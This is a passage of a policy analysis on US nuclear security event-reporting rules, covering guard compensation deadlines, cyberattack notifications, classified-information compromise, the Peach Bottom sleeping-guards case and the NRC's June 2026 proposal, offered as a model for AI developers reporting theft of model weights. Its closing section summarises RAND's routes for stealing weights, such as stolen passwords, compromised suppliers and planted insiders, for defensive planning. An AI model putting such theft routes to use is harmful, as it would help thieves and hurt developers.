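It is not entirely clear whether the wording covers faults that nobody caused. The old catch-all in appendix G covered both acts and "the actual condition of such reduction in effectiveness", but the current one mentions only acts. The guide nevertheless lists dim lighting and the loss of one of a site's two alarm stations, both of which can happen without anyone acting. The introduction to section 73.1210 also mentions equipment failures and design deficiencies, so a licensee would be unwise to rely on the narrower wording to leave such a fault out of its log.

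### A detector fails at 02:00

Suppose the detector on one stretch of a reactor site's perimeter fails at 02:00. The supervisor in the alarm station sees the fault immediately, so 02:00 is also the time of discovery. The security plan gives the licensee ten minutes to compensate for the failure, an illustrative figure that matches the usual one in the 1987 guide.

In the simplest case, a guard with a radio arrives at 02:07 and can see the whole stretch. The licensee has compensated for the failure, so it does not have to call the NRC, but it must record the event by 02:00 the next day. The ten-minute limit applies to the substitute, not the repair, so a guard may have to watch the fence for days while the site waits for a part. If the supervisor finds that guard asleep at 04:00, the compensatory measure has become ineffective. The guide's definition of "uncompensated" then suggests that the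 licensee must call the NRC by noon, although the licensee might argue that it replaced the guard within ten minutes of finding out.

If the first guard does not arrive until 02:25, the licensee has missed the limit by 15 minutes. Someone could have crossed the fence in that time without setting off the alarm, so the licensee must call by 10:00. It could argue that the eight hours began at 02:10, when the failure became reportable, but that would move the deadline only to 10:10. Under appendix G, the call would have been due by 03:00, unless the licensee could rely on the exception in the 1991 letter.

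The licensee would also have good reason to search the area, because the NRC's 1991 letter told licensees to begin a thorough search at once if someone could have got in undetected, looking for intruders, sabotage devices and signs of tampering. The licensee would still have to make the eight-hour call if the search found nothing, and a cut cable might trigger the shorter deadlines for tampering or intrusion. The licensee must also follow the eight-hour call with a written report within 60 days, though the NRC has proposed dropping that requirement for these events.

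In the last case, the guard arrives on time at 02:07. At 05:00, the technician who has come to repair the detector tells the supervisor that it has pointed too high since maintenance several months ago, and that anyone crawling could have passed underneath it. This is a newly discovered vulnerability, and its time of discovery is 05:00.

The licensee now has to decide what an intruder could have done with the gap. If someone entering there undetected could have reached a target set before the guards were in position, the licensee must call by 09:00, even though a guard is already watching the fence. If the other defences would still have protected every target set, the licensee has compensated in time and only has to record the vulnerability by 05:00 the next day.

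For vulnerabilities that do not threaten a target set, the rule therefore depends on how quickly the licensee responded once it knew. A gap that lasted for months may need only a log entry, while a 15-minute delay in responding requires a call to the NRC. This looks backwards as a measure of how exposed the site was, but if every old flaw required a call, staff would have a reason not to look for them. A licensee that finds a flaw and covers it promptly can usually just record it in its own log.

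Under this approach, a licensee that seldom tests its detectors will discover few problems and have little to report. The 1987 guide partly addressed this weakness, because the NRC expected licensees to notice the loss of a detector as soon as it happened. But a detector that points in the wrong direction may send no fault signal, in which case only a test would reveal the misalignment.

### Why the test needs a plan and a time limit

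The licensee can answer most of these questions only by consulting its approved security plan. The plan sets out which barriers and detectors the site relies on, what they should do, and how soon the licensee must replace them if they fail. If an extra camera that the plan does not rely on breaks, the failure need not be reported. Without such a plan, an AI developer would need some other agreed description of full protection to apply the same test.

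The time limit matters because equipment breaks at every site. If licensees had to call about every broken detector, the NRC would again get the volume of calls that led to the 1991 letter. If they had to call only when they had failed to act at all, a licensee could always claim that a guard was on the way. With a fixed limit, an inspector can compare the time of the failure with the time the guard arrived.

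The performance-based rules that the NRC proposed in June 2026 would make a power reactor's security plan more important in deciding whether a safeguard has failed. For example, the current rules require lighting of at least 0.2 foot-candles, which an inspector can check with a meter. Under the proposal, licensees could use other technology to detect intruders in the dark. Whether a broken lamp was a security failure would then depend on what the site's plan said about lighting and whether the remaining equipment could still detect intruders.

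The NRC has also proposed to fill a gap in its 1979 security requirements for sites that hold Category II material, the middle grade. The proposal would add performance objectives for the compensatory measures these sites should take when equipment fails. The eight-hour duty already applies to these sites, but it depends on a "required timeframe" for taking these measures. If neither the regulations nor a site's own plan sets one, it is unclear when the licensee would be late.

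## How do the nuclear rules treat cyberattacks and stolen information?

The NRC first tried to apply its test for broken alarms to computers. Under its 2011 proposal, the duty to report a weakness in a plant's cybersecurity would have depended partly on whether the licensee had compensated for it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected that the plants' cybersecurity plans did not define "compensatory" or "uncompensated". The NRC agreed, according to the Federal Register (2015), and based the final rule instead on whether an attack harmed, or could have harmed, a function that the plant depends on.

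Model weights are information on computers, so section 73.77, which covers cyberattacks, and section 95.57, which covers the loss of classified information, may both be closer to the AI case than the rules on fences and guards. The aim of section 95.57 is closer to what an AI developer wants for its weights, because it is meant to keep secrets from getting out, while section 73.77 is meant to keep a reactor's systems working.

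Power reactors have had to report cyberattacks under section 73.77 since May 2016. Before that, they reported them voluntarily. The voluntary reports had alerted the NRC to problems such as malware in suppliers' software updates, but the NRC wanted firm deadlines because an attacker can hit many plants at once. The rule covers only power reactors. A 2006 version would also have covered fuel plants, but the NRC narrowed the scope when it split the cyber rules from the rest. Even the few fuel plants that hold Category I material therefore have no duties under section 73.77.

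### Four time limits

Under the current rule, *Cyber security event notifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a licensee has one hour to report a cyberattack that "adversely impacted" safety, security or emergency preparedness functions, directly or through their support systems. The NRC's guide to the rule, *Cybersecurity Event Notifications* (2023), gives examples such as an attack that disrupts the intrusion alarms or stops the plant from calling for outside help. The deadline applies even if the plant didn't need the affected system at the time.

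The licensee has four hours to report an attack that could have harmed one of these functions but did not. The guide's four-hour events include an attacker disabling the remote control of a vehicle barrier while the barrier was up, even though nobody could have driven in. The industry wanted to replace "could" with "would" in several places, and the NRC refused. It also refused to treat computers outside a target set as less important for reporting. It wanted early reports of failed cyberattacks to warn other plants, as it did with failed physical attacks.

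Two other triggers have the same four-hour limit. One is a "suspected or actual" cyberattack by someone who has physical or electronic access to the protected systems. Under the guide, this includes contractors, vendors and head-office IT staff, even if they aren't allowed to walk around the plant unescorted. Licensees should report these attacks whatever their effect. The other is a call to the police, the FBI or another government agency about a cybersecurity event that no other entry covers.

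The eight-hour limit is for information that may indicate intelligence gathering or planning for a cyberattack. The NRC had proposed four hours for this and moved it to eight after the industry objected. The guide's examples include:

- the theft of a login token for a critical system
- someone near the plant with a laptop and a directional antenna that can scan for wireless networks
- a stranger at a conference who asks unusually specific questions about the plant's defences
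- a website that announces a planned attack.

The licensee must record any vulnerability, weakness or failure in its cyber defences within 24 hours of discovering it, using its corrective action programme. For example, it would record that an employee had plugged an unauthorised memory stick into a critical computer, even if no malware was transferred. If malware was transferred, the licensee would have at most four hours to call the regulator.

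The cyber rule, section 73.77, is more lenient about unexploited weaknesses than the physical security rule. A newly found gap in the fence can require a four-hour call, but a licensee that finds an equally serious flaw in its software only has to record it, as long as nobody has used it. In its 2015 notice, the NRC said the guide would ask for a four-hour report of any event that allowed unauthorised access to a critical computer and that an attacker could exploit. But the 2023 edition lists such events as recordable if no attacker exploited them, though it suggests a voluntary call if the flaw could affect the whole industry.

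The reporting period starts when the licensee recognises the event. Two commenters wanted it to start only after the licensee had determined that the event was reportable, but the NRC replied that determining this could take days. A licensee may first check whether an antivirus alert has an innocent explanation, such as an electrical fault. After that, the NRC's usual advice to call first and retract later applies. The licensee must send a written report within 60 days of a call about an attack by an insider or any attack that caused or could have caused harm. A call about suspected planning doesn't require a written report.

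### How the NRC filters out routine attacks

The NRC did not want calls about routine malware and scans, so its reporting criteria depend mainly on how far an attack gets. The computers that perform or support the protected functions are called critical digital assets. Plants keep many of them on networks that are disconnected from all others or behind a data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. The guide doesn't call for a four-hour report if an attack reaches only a less protected network or the plant's defences stop it at the boundary, as long as nobody exploits a critical digital asset.

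According to the Federal Register, the Nuclear Energy Institute argued that reporting the many malware attempts on less protected networks would burden both licensees and the NRC. The NRC then narrowed the draft guide's example to attacks found on critical systems or protected networks.

When an attack fails at the boundary, the licensee may still have to report it within eight hours if the attacker appears to be preparing for another. The activity must generally be coordinated or targeted, and the licensee's security staff must find the information credible. The guide's test of credibility resembles the one the NRC used for bomb threats in 1987. The NRC kept this test for cyberattacks even though it had dropped the word "credible" from its rule on physical threats a few months earlier.

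A phishing attack shows how these filters work together. If a plant's staff receive the same fraudulent email as thousands of other people, the licensee has nothing to report. If the attacker emails one engineer and then phones to persuade the engineer to open the attachment, the guide lists this as an event to report within eight hours. The deadline is the same if hidden malware then copies data out of the office network. It drops to four hours if the malware gets into a critical digital asset and could have harmed a protected function, and to one hour if it did harm one.

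In this example, the theft of data has the longest deadline, because the NRC treats it as preparation for an attack on the plant. Theft from a critical digital asset itself has a shorter deadline. The guide gives four hours if the attack breaches the computer's confidentiality without affecting the plant's functions, although the guide's glossary could support a one-hour deadline. When a commenter asked the NRC to add attempts to steal business secrets to its cyber examples, the NRC declined because such secrets are outside the scope of the cybersecurity rule. A developer's weights are much more like a business secret than a reactor's control system, so a direct copy of section 73.77 would put the theft of weights in the category with the longest deadline or leave it out.

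The NRC still encourages licensees to report attacks on their business networks voluntarily, since such an attack may reveal a threat to other plants.

### Ten years without a notification

In its June 2026 proposal, the NRC said that "no licensee has made a notification under these provisions". The rule had then been binding for just over ten years. According to the NRC, licensees had instead reported incidents through the general channels (sections 50.72 and 50.73 for safety events and section 73.1200 for security events). The proposal does not give the number of these reports or describe any of them.

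One possible explanation is that hardly any attacks qualified. An attacker on the internet has no direct route into a disconnected network, and older plants run many functions on analogue equipment that malware can't affect. This could largely explain the lack of reports in the one-hour and four-hour tiers. But the NRC's own account implies that there were some incidents, since licensees reported them elsewhere. The guide also says that many of its examples came from events at nuclear facilities or from licensees asking whether to report something. Some of those events may have happened before 2016 or needed only a log entry.

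The NRC's explanation is that the channel was redundant. Section 73.77 partly supports this, because it doesn't require a separate notification for an event that is also reportable under section 50.72 or 50.73. However, it also calls for notifications under those sections to state which part of section 73.77 applies. If licensees had done this, the NRC would presumably have some reports that cited the rule. Section 73.1200 is also too recent to explain most of the decade, since licensees did not have to comply with it until January 2024, though they may have used its predecessor.

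Redundancy is a weaker explanation for the eight-hour tier. A stolen login token does not by itself impair a safety system, and it does not clearly fit the lists in section 73.1200 unless the licensee also calls the police. Licensees might have filed some cases as suspicious activity reports, but the NRC does not mention those. It is hard to believe that in ten years nobody made a targeted attempt to learn about the cyber defences of any US reactor. Licensees probably reported such attempts elsewhere or voluntarily, or decided that they were not targeted or credible enough to require a report. If licensees often dismissed attempts this way, the threshold was too high in practice, or they interpreted it too much in their own favour.

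Poor detection is the most worrying possibility and the hardest to assess. Malware from a maintenance laptop could sit on an isolated network without any scan recognising it, and there would be no notifications whether the network was clean or the malware had gone unnoticed. The NRC could narrow the explanations by comparing the number of cyber-related reports in its other channels with the weaknesses licensees have recorded in their corrective action programmes. If those records contained many near misses and the other channels held few reports, the reporting thresholds would probably explain the lack of notifications.

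The lack of notifications is therefore weak evidence about how often attackers target nuclear plants, but better evidence about the rule's design. The rule created a separate duty to report cyberattacks, with four time limits and its own guide, yet the NRC received no notifications under it. The NRC had at least learned about infected software updates through the earlier voluntary scheme.

### What would replace section 73.77

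The NRC proposes to abolish the separate notifications and withdraw the guide. Licensees would have to report a cyberattack only if it "adversely impacted a safety or security function", and would do so through the general channels. If an attack impaired a security function, the licensee would normally have eight hours to call instead of one, under a new entry in section 73.1200, and would not have to send a written report. If a licensee later found that a cyberattack had caused an event it had already reported, it would have to tell the NRC.

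The change, which the NRC describes as a simplification, would remove several duties. The new text has no entry for attacks that could have done harm, for suspected insiders or for signs of planning, and it drops the requirement to record weaknesses within 24 hours. The general rules would still cover some of these cases, such as tampering with a reactor's controls or suspicious attempts to get non-public information from staff. Licensees would probably keep recording weaknesses, since their cybersecurity plans already describe how they use the corrective action programme for this. But a failed attack on a critical computer, which is the closest equivalent to a near miss, would no longer have its own reporting requirement.

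If the channel was redundant, it makes sense to redirect licensees to the ones they already use, but those general channels have no entry for cyberattacks equivalent to the "could have" tier. Redundancy therefore doesn't justify dropping that tier, and the NRC does not separately explain why it no longer needs those reports.

### Classified information and suspected compromise

Section 95.57 applies to companies that hold a facility clearance, which is the government's permission to access classified information. For nuclear companies, that information can include the design of uranium enrichment equipment. The concern is what security officials call a compromise, in which an unauthorised person may learn the information even if no document goes missing.

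The current rule, *Reports*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets different reporting requirements depending on whether someone may have broken the law. A company must report any "alleged or suspected violation" of the laws on classified information, including theft, within one hour, and confirm it in writing within 30 days. It must log other losses, compromises and possible compromises, and send the NRC a copy of the log every month.

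Suppose an enrichment company finds that someone used an employee's password at night to open a file of classified designs. The file is still there, and the system cannot show whether anyone copied it. If the company suspects theft, it must report the incident within an hour. If it believes a colleague borrowed the password to finish some work, it can log the incident instead, and the NRC may not hear of it for weeks. The company therefore has to judge the person's motive while it still knows little about what happened.

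The NRC has proposed to remove that distinction. A company would have to report any confirmed or "reasonably suspected" loss or compromise within one hour of discovery and follow up in writing within 48 hours. The monthly logs would end. The wider proposal is meant to reduce burdens, but this part would make the duty stricter for incidents that companies now only log.

The nuclear rules already require a report within one hour when theft is suspected, and under the proposal, suspicion of any kind of compromise would be enough to require a report. Copying information leaves the original in place, so proof of a theft may never appear, but a duty based on reasonable suspicion would begin with an unexplained login.

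Under the proposal, a company that suspects a compromise but then determines that none occurred would also have to send the NRC a written report documenting this within 48 hours of that determination. The NRC could then question the company's reasoning. However, the proposed text does not say how certain the company must be, so a company could still conclude that nothing was stolen when the logs that would show a theft are missing.

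The proposed text has a drafting flaw because it requires the written confirmation within 48 hours "of the event", while the NRC's explanation implies that both deadlines run from discovery. Companies often discover that someone has copied their data weeks or months later, when the 48 hours would already have passed. The present rule has a similar problem because its one-hour deadline also runs from the event.

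Very few companies have to follow these rules in full. In its *Draft OMB Supporting Statement*, an estimate of the paperwork that the rules create, the NRC counted about 20 licensees with duties under this part of the regulations, of which only four held classified information. It allowed for 48 logs a year, one a month from each of the four, and an hour's work on each. The table has no line for one-hour reports, so it doesn't show how often companies suspect a theft. The NRC could probably handle a call about every reasonable suspicion from so few companies. Only a handful of developers train the most advanced AI models, so the same rule would be easier to apply to them than to thousands of companies with ordinary trade secrets.

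The table compares the present duties with the proposed ones.

| Event | Now | Under the June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack impairs a reactor's security function | 1 hour | 8 hours, unless a faster entry applies |
| Cyberattack impairs a reactor's safety function | 1 hour | Deadline in the general safety rules |
| Cyberattack could have done harm but did not | 4 hours | No specific duty |
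| Suspected cyberattack by an insider | 4 hours | No specific duty unless it impairs a function |
| Signs of planning for a cyberattack | 8 hours | No specific duty, but may count as suspicious activity |
| Unexploited weakness in cybersecurity | Record within 24 hours | No specific duty |
| Suspected theft of classified information | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Other possible compromise of classified information | Monthly log | 1 hour, if reasonably suspected |

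Neither change is final, because both belong to the security rule that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists for January 2027. Until a final rule takes effect, section 73.77 and the current version of section 95.57 remain binding. In March 2026, the NRC extended section 73.77 to plants licensed under its new scheme for advanced reactors. Three months later, it proposed to abolish most of that section.

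## What happens to the reports, and has the system worked?

A licensee first reports by calling the NRC Headquarters Operations Center, and may use any phone that gets the message through in time. The NRC once proposed that anyone reporting an attack on a site should also give an authentication code. A commenter called this complex and burdensome, and the NRC (2022) agreed in its replies to comments on the rule that the center could act without the code.

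The rules put speed ahead of secrecy for most information. Under the eCFR text, a caller in an emergency may use an ordinary line to discuss Safeguards Information, the NRC's label for sensitive but unclassified details of a site's defences. Classified details normally require a secure line. If that line is down, perhaps because of the attack, the licensee must still call on time, leave out the classified details and tell the NRC that it has no secure line. If the event is serious enough, NRC managers can direct the licensee to give those details over the ordinary line.

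The NRC can also ask the licensee to keep the line open. During an attack, the licensee may first make the plant safe, start its defence and finish its other urgent calls. It must then put someone on the line who knows the site's security, operations or emergency response. If it learns something significant later, it has to call again.

### The written report and the right to retract

The licensee must usually send the NRC a written report within 60 days of the call. Power reactor licensees use the same form as for safety events, and other licensees write a letter. The report must be clear enough for a reader who understands nuclear security but doesn't know the site. It contains much of the same information as an entry in the site's log. The log stays on site, but NRC staff can compare written reports from several sites and look for a common fault.

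Some calls need no written report. One exemption covers events that a licensee reports only because it has dealt with the police. If a case like the car at Oconee happened today, the licensee would not have to send the NRC a written report if it reported the event under that entry alone.

A licensee that later decides an event was not reportable can retract its report by phoning again and giving its reasons. For example, its first information may have been wrong, or the police may have concluded that nobody meant any harm. If it retracts before sending the written report, it no longer has to send one, but if it has already sent the report, it must send a revised version that documents the retraction.

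If a licensee reclassifies an event as one that only needs to be logged, the NRC may have little more than its notes of two phone calls until an inspector reads the log.

Inspectors do this during periodic visits, when they check the licensee's performance against the regulations and the site's security plan. One category of violations in the NRC enforcement policy includes failing to make a required report. An inspector can therefore catch a licensee that logged an event it should have phoned in, but will find it much harder to catch one that never wrote the event down.

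### What outsiders can see

The public can read some notifications, such as Duke's short notice about Oconee, but much of the detail is withheld. Licensees must follow special rules for marking, storing and sending any written report that contains Safeguards Information. The NRC says it has historically expected people to treat this information more like classified material, and licensees may currently store it only on computers with no network connection. The June 2026 proposal would let authorised staff view it over a network and discuss it by phone using approved commercial encryption, but it would not give the public access.

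The secrecy is reasonable because a report about a blind spot in a fence would help an attacker until the licensee fixed it, and might help attackers at other sites for longer. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether licensees report what they should, because that would require comparing the calls with the logs and the security plans, which outsiders cannot see.

The number of calls would not show whether the system has worked, because more calls could mean more intruders, better detection or more cautious licensees. Retractions are just as ambiguous. A site that often retracts its reports may have poor judgement, or it may be calling when in doubt, as the NRC advises. Successes are also hard to see, because if a call led another plant to post extra guards and an attacker gave up, there might be no public record.

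The NRC's rule on physical security events also sets no specific deadline for reporting the theft of Safeguards Information, which includes a site's unclassified defence plans. In 2011 the NRC proposed that licensees notify it within one hour of any loss or theft of this information. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked for eight hours if there was no theft and no specific threat. The NRC then dropped the requirement and left the matter to procedures in the licensees' own security plans. A licensee would probably call the police about such a theft, and that call would require it to notify the NRC within four hours.

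### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

Some of the best public evidence about the system comes from a failure that was revealed outside it. In March 2007, a former security manager for Wackenhut, the contractor that supplied guards to the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, wrote to the NRC inspectors stationed there. He alleged that guards exhausted by overtime and 12-hour shifts were napping on duty for ten minutes or more, and that colleagues woke them in time to answer supervisors' radio checks.

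The manager also wrote that the guards were afraid to complain and that Exelon, the plant's owner, knew about the problem. He suggested that the NRC investigate covertly, for example with cameras in the guard towers and the staging area, where guards not on patrol wait in case of an attack.

Most of what is known about the NRC's response comes from *NRC's Response to Security-Related Concerns at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, an inquiry by the agency's inspector general. Regional staff decided that the letter raised no immediate safety issue, partly because the NRC had looked into similar complaints in 2005 and had not confirmed them. One engineer also thought the letter was contradictory because it said that colleagues had seen guards asleep in the towers but also that the towers hid the guards from view. Staff did not ask the manager to explain because he had told the NRC not to contact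 him. He later told the inspector general that he would have named guards who could confirm the story.

The regional office referred the concerns to Exelon, although NRC guidance said not to refer allegations against a licensee's management to the licensee. At the manager's request, the referral did not mention the letter. It also left out the suggestion to watch the staging area and the details of how the guards were defeating the radio checks.

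Exelon's two investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards, none of them from the team that was later filmed sleeping. The investigators concentrated on the towers, which the NRC had mentioned, and never visited the staging area. They reported that they could not substantiate the concerns. An NRC inspector doubted that some of Exelon's checks would catch a sleeping guard, but he accepted Exelon's answer after a phone call about how often the company made random radio checks. The NRC closed the case on 22 August. Its inspectors had inspected security at the plant that spring, starting on the day of the referral, but had not looked into the allegation.

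On 10 September, a reporter from WCBS, a New York television station, told the NRC that he had a video of inattentive guards at Peach Bottom. He gave less detail than the letter had, but this time the regional office treated the allegation as potentially significant on the same day. A guard had filmed his colleagues four times between March and August. The video showed ten guards from one team, on day and night shifts, in the staging area, where the door was locked and a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside.

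The inspector general found that the regional office had been inconsistent in how seriously it took the two allegations and had barely tried to verify what Exelon told it. The NRC's internal review, *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008), was less critical. It concluded that staff had followed the agency's process on two of the letter's three concerns, and that asking Exelon for more information might not have changed the outcome.

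That view has some support. Guards at the plant kept denying that they knew of sleeping colleagues even after the video came out, so more interviews by Exelon might have achieved little. But the letter had warned that guards would keep quiet in interviews. For that reason it proposed cameras, and it named the staging area as a place to put them.

The NRC also said in its defence that the early information was too limited to confirm the claims, and that one sleeping guard does not put a whole site at risk because plants have several layers of protection. The second point is true of one guard, but it is less reassuring when members of a team cover for each other. At Turkey Point, a Florida plant with guards from the same contractor, NRC investigators found that some guards had acted as lookouts while others slept, according to CBS News.

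NRC headquarters knew that the problem extended beyond Peach Bottom. In an internal email on 20 September 2007, the day regional staff reviewed the video, an NRC official wrote that there were already enough other examples of inattentive guards to justify a notice to the industry. Those cases might have made the March letter more believable, but the regional office had mainly considered Peach Bottom's own history of unconfirmed complaints.

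### Did anyone break the reporting rule?

It is uncertain whether Exelon should have notified the NRC. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined how the agency handled the letter, not whether Exelon met its duties under section 73.71. The guards in the video were not assigned to posts at the time, so it would be hard to argue that they had left a way in for an intruder, which was the usual reason for a one-hour call about a weakened safeguard. But they had to be ready to respond to an attack. If they were asleep, the site was probably less secure than its plan required, and appendix G would have required at least a log entry.

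The company could only report or log what it knew. According to a penalty record compiled by Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate violations, NRC investigators found that several guards had deliberately not told their supervisors about sleeping colleagues. Under the current rule, the reporting period starts when the problem becomes known to anyone whose position or experience should enable them to recognise it. If a site counts only supervisors and managers as such people, guards could prevent the period from starting by hiding an event from them. According to the letter, Exelon's managers did know, but the inspector general's inquiry did not try to establish whether that was true.

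Shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped at Peach Bottom. The NRC got its information from a former employee's letter and a guard's video, and the video reached it through a television station. A company's duty to report is therefore much weaker if its staff are afraid to speak up. The NRC seems to have recognised this in its follow-up. According to its *Closure of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Confirmatory Action Letter*, Exelon still had to complete surveys of security staff at its other sites on whether they felt free to raise safety concerns.

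Peach Bottom shows that a routine inspection, a warning from a former manager and an investigation by the licensee can all fail to expose the same problem within a few months. But it is a single case from almost 20 years ago, and it became public because someone filmed it, so we can't tell from it how often guards or licensees hide failures.

### How large was the penalty?

In January 2009, the NRC proposed a $65,000 fine for Peach Bottom, citing a violation of section 73.55, the rule on physical protection at power reactors, rather than the reporting rule. It had proposed a $130,000 fine for Turkey Point in April 2008. World Nuclear News' *NRC responds to plant security violations* quotes the agency as giving Exelon credit for "prompt and comprehensive corrective actions". Exelon replaced Wackenhut's guards with its own at all ten of its nuclear plants, which probably hurt the contractor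 more than the fine hurt Exelon.

The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group whose letter had prompted the inspector general's inquiry, thought the fine was far too small. In *Peter Stockton's Comments to NRC's Regulatory Information Conference Seminar*, Stockton called it "no deterrent at all" and compared it with Exelon's 2008 profit of $2.7 billion. At that rate, Exelon earned enough to cover the $65,000 fine in about 13 minutes. Stockton calculated that the NRC could have fined the company up to $23 million by applying the maximum of $130,000 a day from the March letter until the video's release in September.

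Stockton's $23 million figure assumes a violation on every day of those six months, while the video showed four occasions. One maximum daily fine for each occasion would come to $520,000, still eight times what the NRC proposed. But a larger fine for sleeping guards might not make licensees more honest about them. If the penalty is the same whether the company reports a failure or a journalist finds it, the company has a reason to hope nobody finds out. A fine encourages reporting only if it is clearly larger for a failure the company hid.

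POGO also objected to asking licensees to investigate their own management, which it called an inherent conflict of interest. When the inspector general made a similar criticism, NRC staff replied that the licensee is in the best position to find out what its guards are doing, and that the agency lacks the resources to verify every answer. These are reasonable arguments for letting the licensee investigate first, but they don't explain why the NRC accepted Exelon's answer with so little checking when its own inspectors were already visiting the site.

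### The dispute over burden

The nuclear industry has mostly complained that the system demands too many reports, too quickly. When the NRC proposed its new rule in 2011, the Nuclear Energy Institute called the 15-minute deadline unrealistic and warned that the call could distract staff from defending the site. It suggested "approximately 15 minutes" or no such deadline. The NRC refused, because an attack on one site might be part of a coordinated attack on several.

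The institute also wanted the time allowed for reporting to start only once the licensee had decided that an event was reportable. That would have let a slow decision postpone the deadline indefinitely. The NRC instead adopted its current definition of the time of discovery, which is close to other wording the institute had suggested.

The NRC was more sympathetic on less urgent events. It generally allowed one hour for reporting events that actually affected security, four hours for those that could have, and eight hours for other failures. The institute persuaded it to move uncompensated failures from one hour to eight. The institute also asked for eight hours when a site loses track of one of its own guns, but the NRC allowed only four. B&W Nuclear Operations, which makes nuclear fuel and components, wanted to merge all the four-hour and eight-hour events into a 24-hour group, but the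 NRC said it needed to hear of the more significant ones sooner.

Some of the changes were small and hard to object to. For instance, licensees do not have to log five or fewer stray live rounds. They also do not have to log lost blank cartridges, because guards inevitably drop some during training exercises.

The sharpest disagreement was about intent. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to exclude several kinds of event if nobody had meant harm. Brian Yip, who commented as a private citizen, argued that licensees should report every attempt to bring in contraband. He warned that otherwise a licensee could decide that a smuggled gun was an innocent mistake and merely log it, and the NRC might not read the log for a year. The NRC agreed with Yip, replying that licensees lack the staff and qualifications to judge intent, and that only its own investigators, the intelligence agencies or the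 police could do so.

By 2024, the NRC's guidance was nearly the opposite. Its guide lets a licensee decide on its own, within the deadline, that a forgotten pistol was an honest mistake and record it in the log. The rule's wording had not changed in the meantime. The guide therefore brings back the problem Yip described, although the NRC had accepted his argument two years earlier.

The 2024 guide was part of a wider response to industry complaints. After the 2023 rule came out, licensees objected to some of its definitions and deadlines and to the procedure for contacting local air traffic control towers, and they asked for exemptions. In 2024 the NRC revised three guides, which cover event notifications, suspicious activity and the rules on guards' weapons. In July 2025 it held a public meeting on the problems it could solve only by changing the rule.

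### What the June 2026 proposal would change

Several of the proposed changes to physical security reporting are modest. For example, a licensee that sees a suspicious drone would contact the "applicable FAA facility" instead of the local control tower. (The FAA, or Federal Aviation Administration, runs air traffic control.) The NRC says this would give licensees more flexibility and fit better with the FAA's workload and use of airspace.

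The definition of contraband would no longer include disease-causing agents, because the NRC doesn't think guards can reasonably be expected to detect them. It would also exclude electronic devices that threaten classified information, which other rules already cover. At least one change would add a duty, requiring licensees to notify the NRC of thefts of spent fuel or high-level waste from their sites as well as from shipments.

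The largest change is to the written reports. Licensees would no longer have to send one after a 15-minute or eight-hour notification, but they would still have to after most one-hour and four-hour notifications, such as one about a failed attempt to enter the protected area. The NRC argues that its staff would go to the site promptly after an attack, and that their records and the licensee's would be sufficient. It considers eight-hour events to be of low significance and says that inspectors can document any follow-up at their next routine security inspection.

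The argument about attacks is fairly convincing for a real assault, which NRC staff would investigate in any case. It is weaker for a warning of an attack that never happens, which must also be reported within 15 minutes but may get much less attention afterwards.

For eight-hour events, the change could leave a gap in the records. The current rule does not require licensees to log an event if they have already notified the NRC about it, presumably because the written report will contain the same details. If the NRC ends the written report and keeps this exemption, section 73.1210 will require a licensee to record the cause of a broken detector if a guard arrived on time, but not if the guard arrived late. Another rule would still require power reactors to track the failure in their corrective action programmes. Other sites may have no equivalent duty, as the NRC pointed out in 2022 when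 it refused to abolish the log. The simplest solution would be to require a log entry whenever no written report is due.

The NRC would also lose a way of comparing sites. Under the current rule, it no longer collects copies of the logs, so without written reports it would have to rely on phone calls and inspectors' notes to spot the same failure at several plants.

The NRC estimates that its proposal would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with almost all of the savings going to industry. But the estimate is for the whole package, which also covers drug testing, workers' fatigue, guard training and the storage of spent fuel. The NRC lists simpler notifications among the benefits it describes qualitatively, so the total is of little use for estimating the cost of reporting.

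The proposal's critics have concentrated on other parts of it. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' press release *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, argues that the aim is simply to let reactor owners spend less on security. The group objects that some plants could replace their armed response forces with local police, and that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It welcomes stronger protection for certain fuels that terrorists could use in a weapon. The press release does not mention event notifications, written reports or logs.

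Lyman also complains that the NRC recently eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which it had set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This affects reporting because the current rule requires licensees to send a copy of every written report to that office's director. The NRC's case for dropping many of those reports also depends on its staff following up events on site, so it matters whether the people who did that work are still at the agency.

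## What attempts to steal AI models and secrets are publicly known?

The NRC publishes at least some notices of security events at nuclear sites, but nobody publishes a comparable list for AI developers. Information about attempted thefts comes from journalists, court cases and the companies themselves. The public cases include two leaks of weights and several thefts or suspected thefts of other secrets. As of early December 2026, they do not seem to include a confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a leading developer and copying a secret model's weights.

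### How a developer can lose its weights

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from a study by RAND (2024), a US research organisation, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The study identifies 38 "attack vectors", or routes by which someone could get the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. These routes include stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, physical entry, and bribed or planted employees.

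RAND also defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should withstand those agencies' top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND thought that no developer could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop.

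Weights are attractive to a thief because running a model costs far less than training it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimates that producing about 750 words with such a model costs less than half a cent. The size of the files helps the defender by slowing theft. Copying two terabytes of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours, but more than 18 days if the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed. RAND recommends physical limits of this kind.

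A model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, is much harder to keep secret than the weights. More employees need to know it, and RAND points out that an engineer could memorize it and leave with it. The same is true of many training methods. This may be one reason most known cases involve secrets other than weights.

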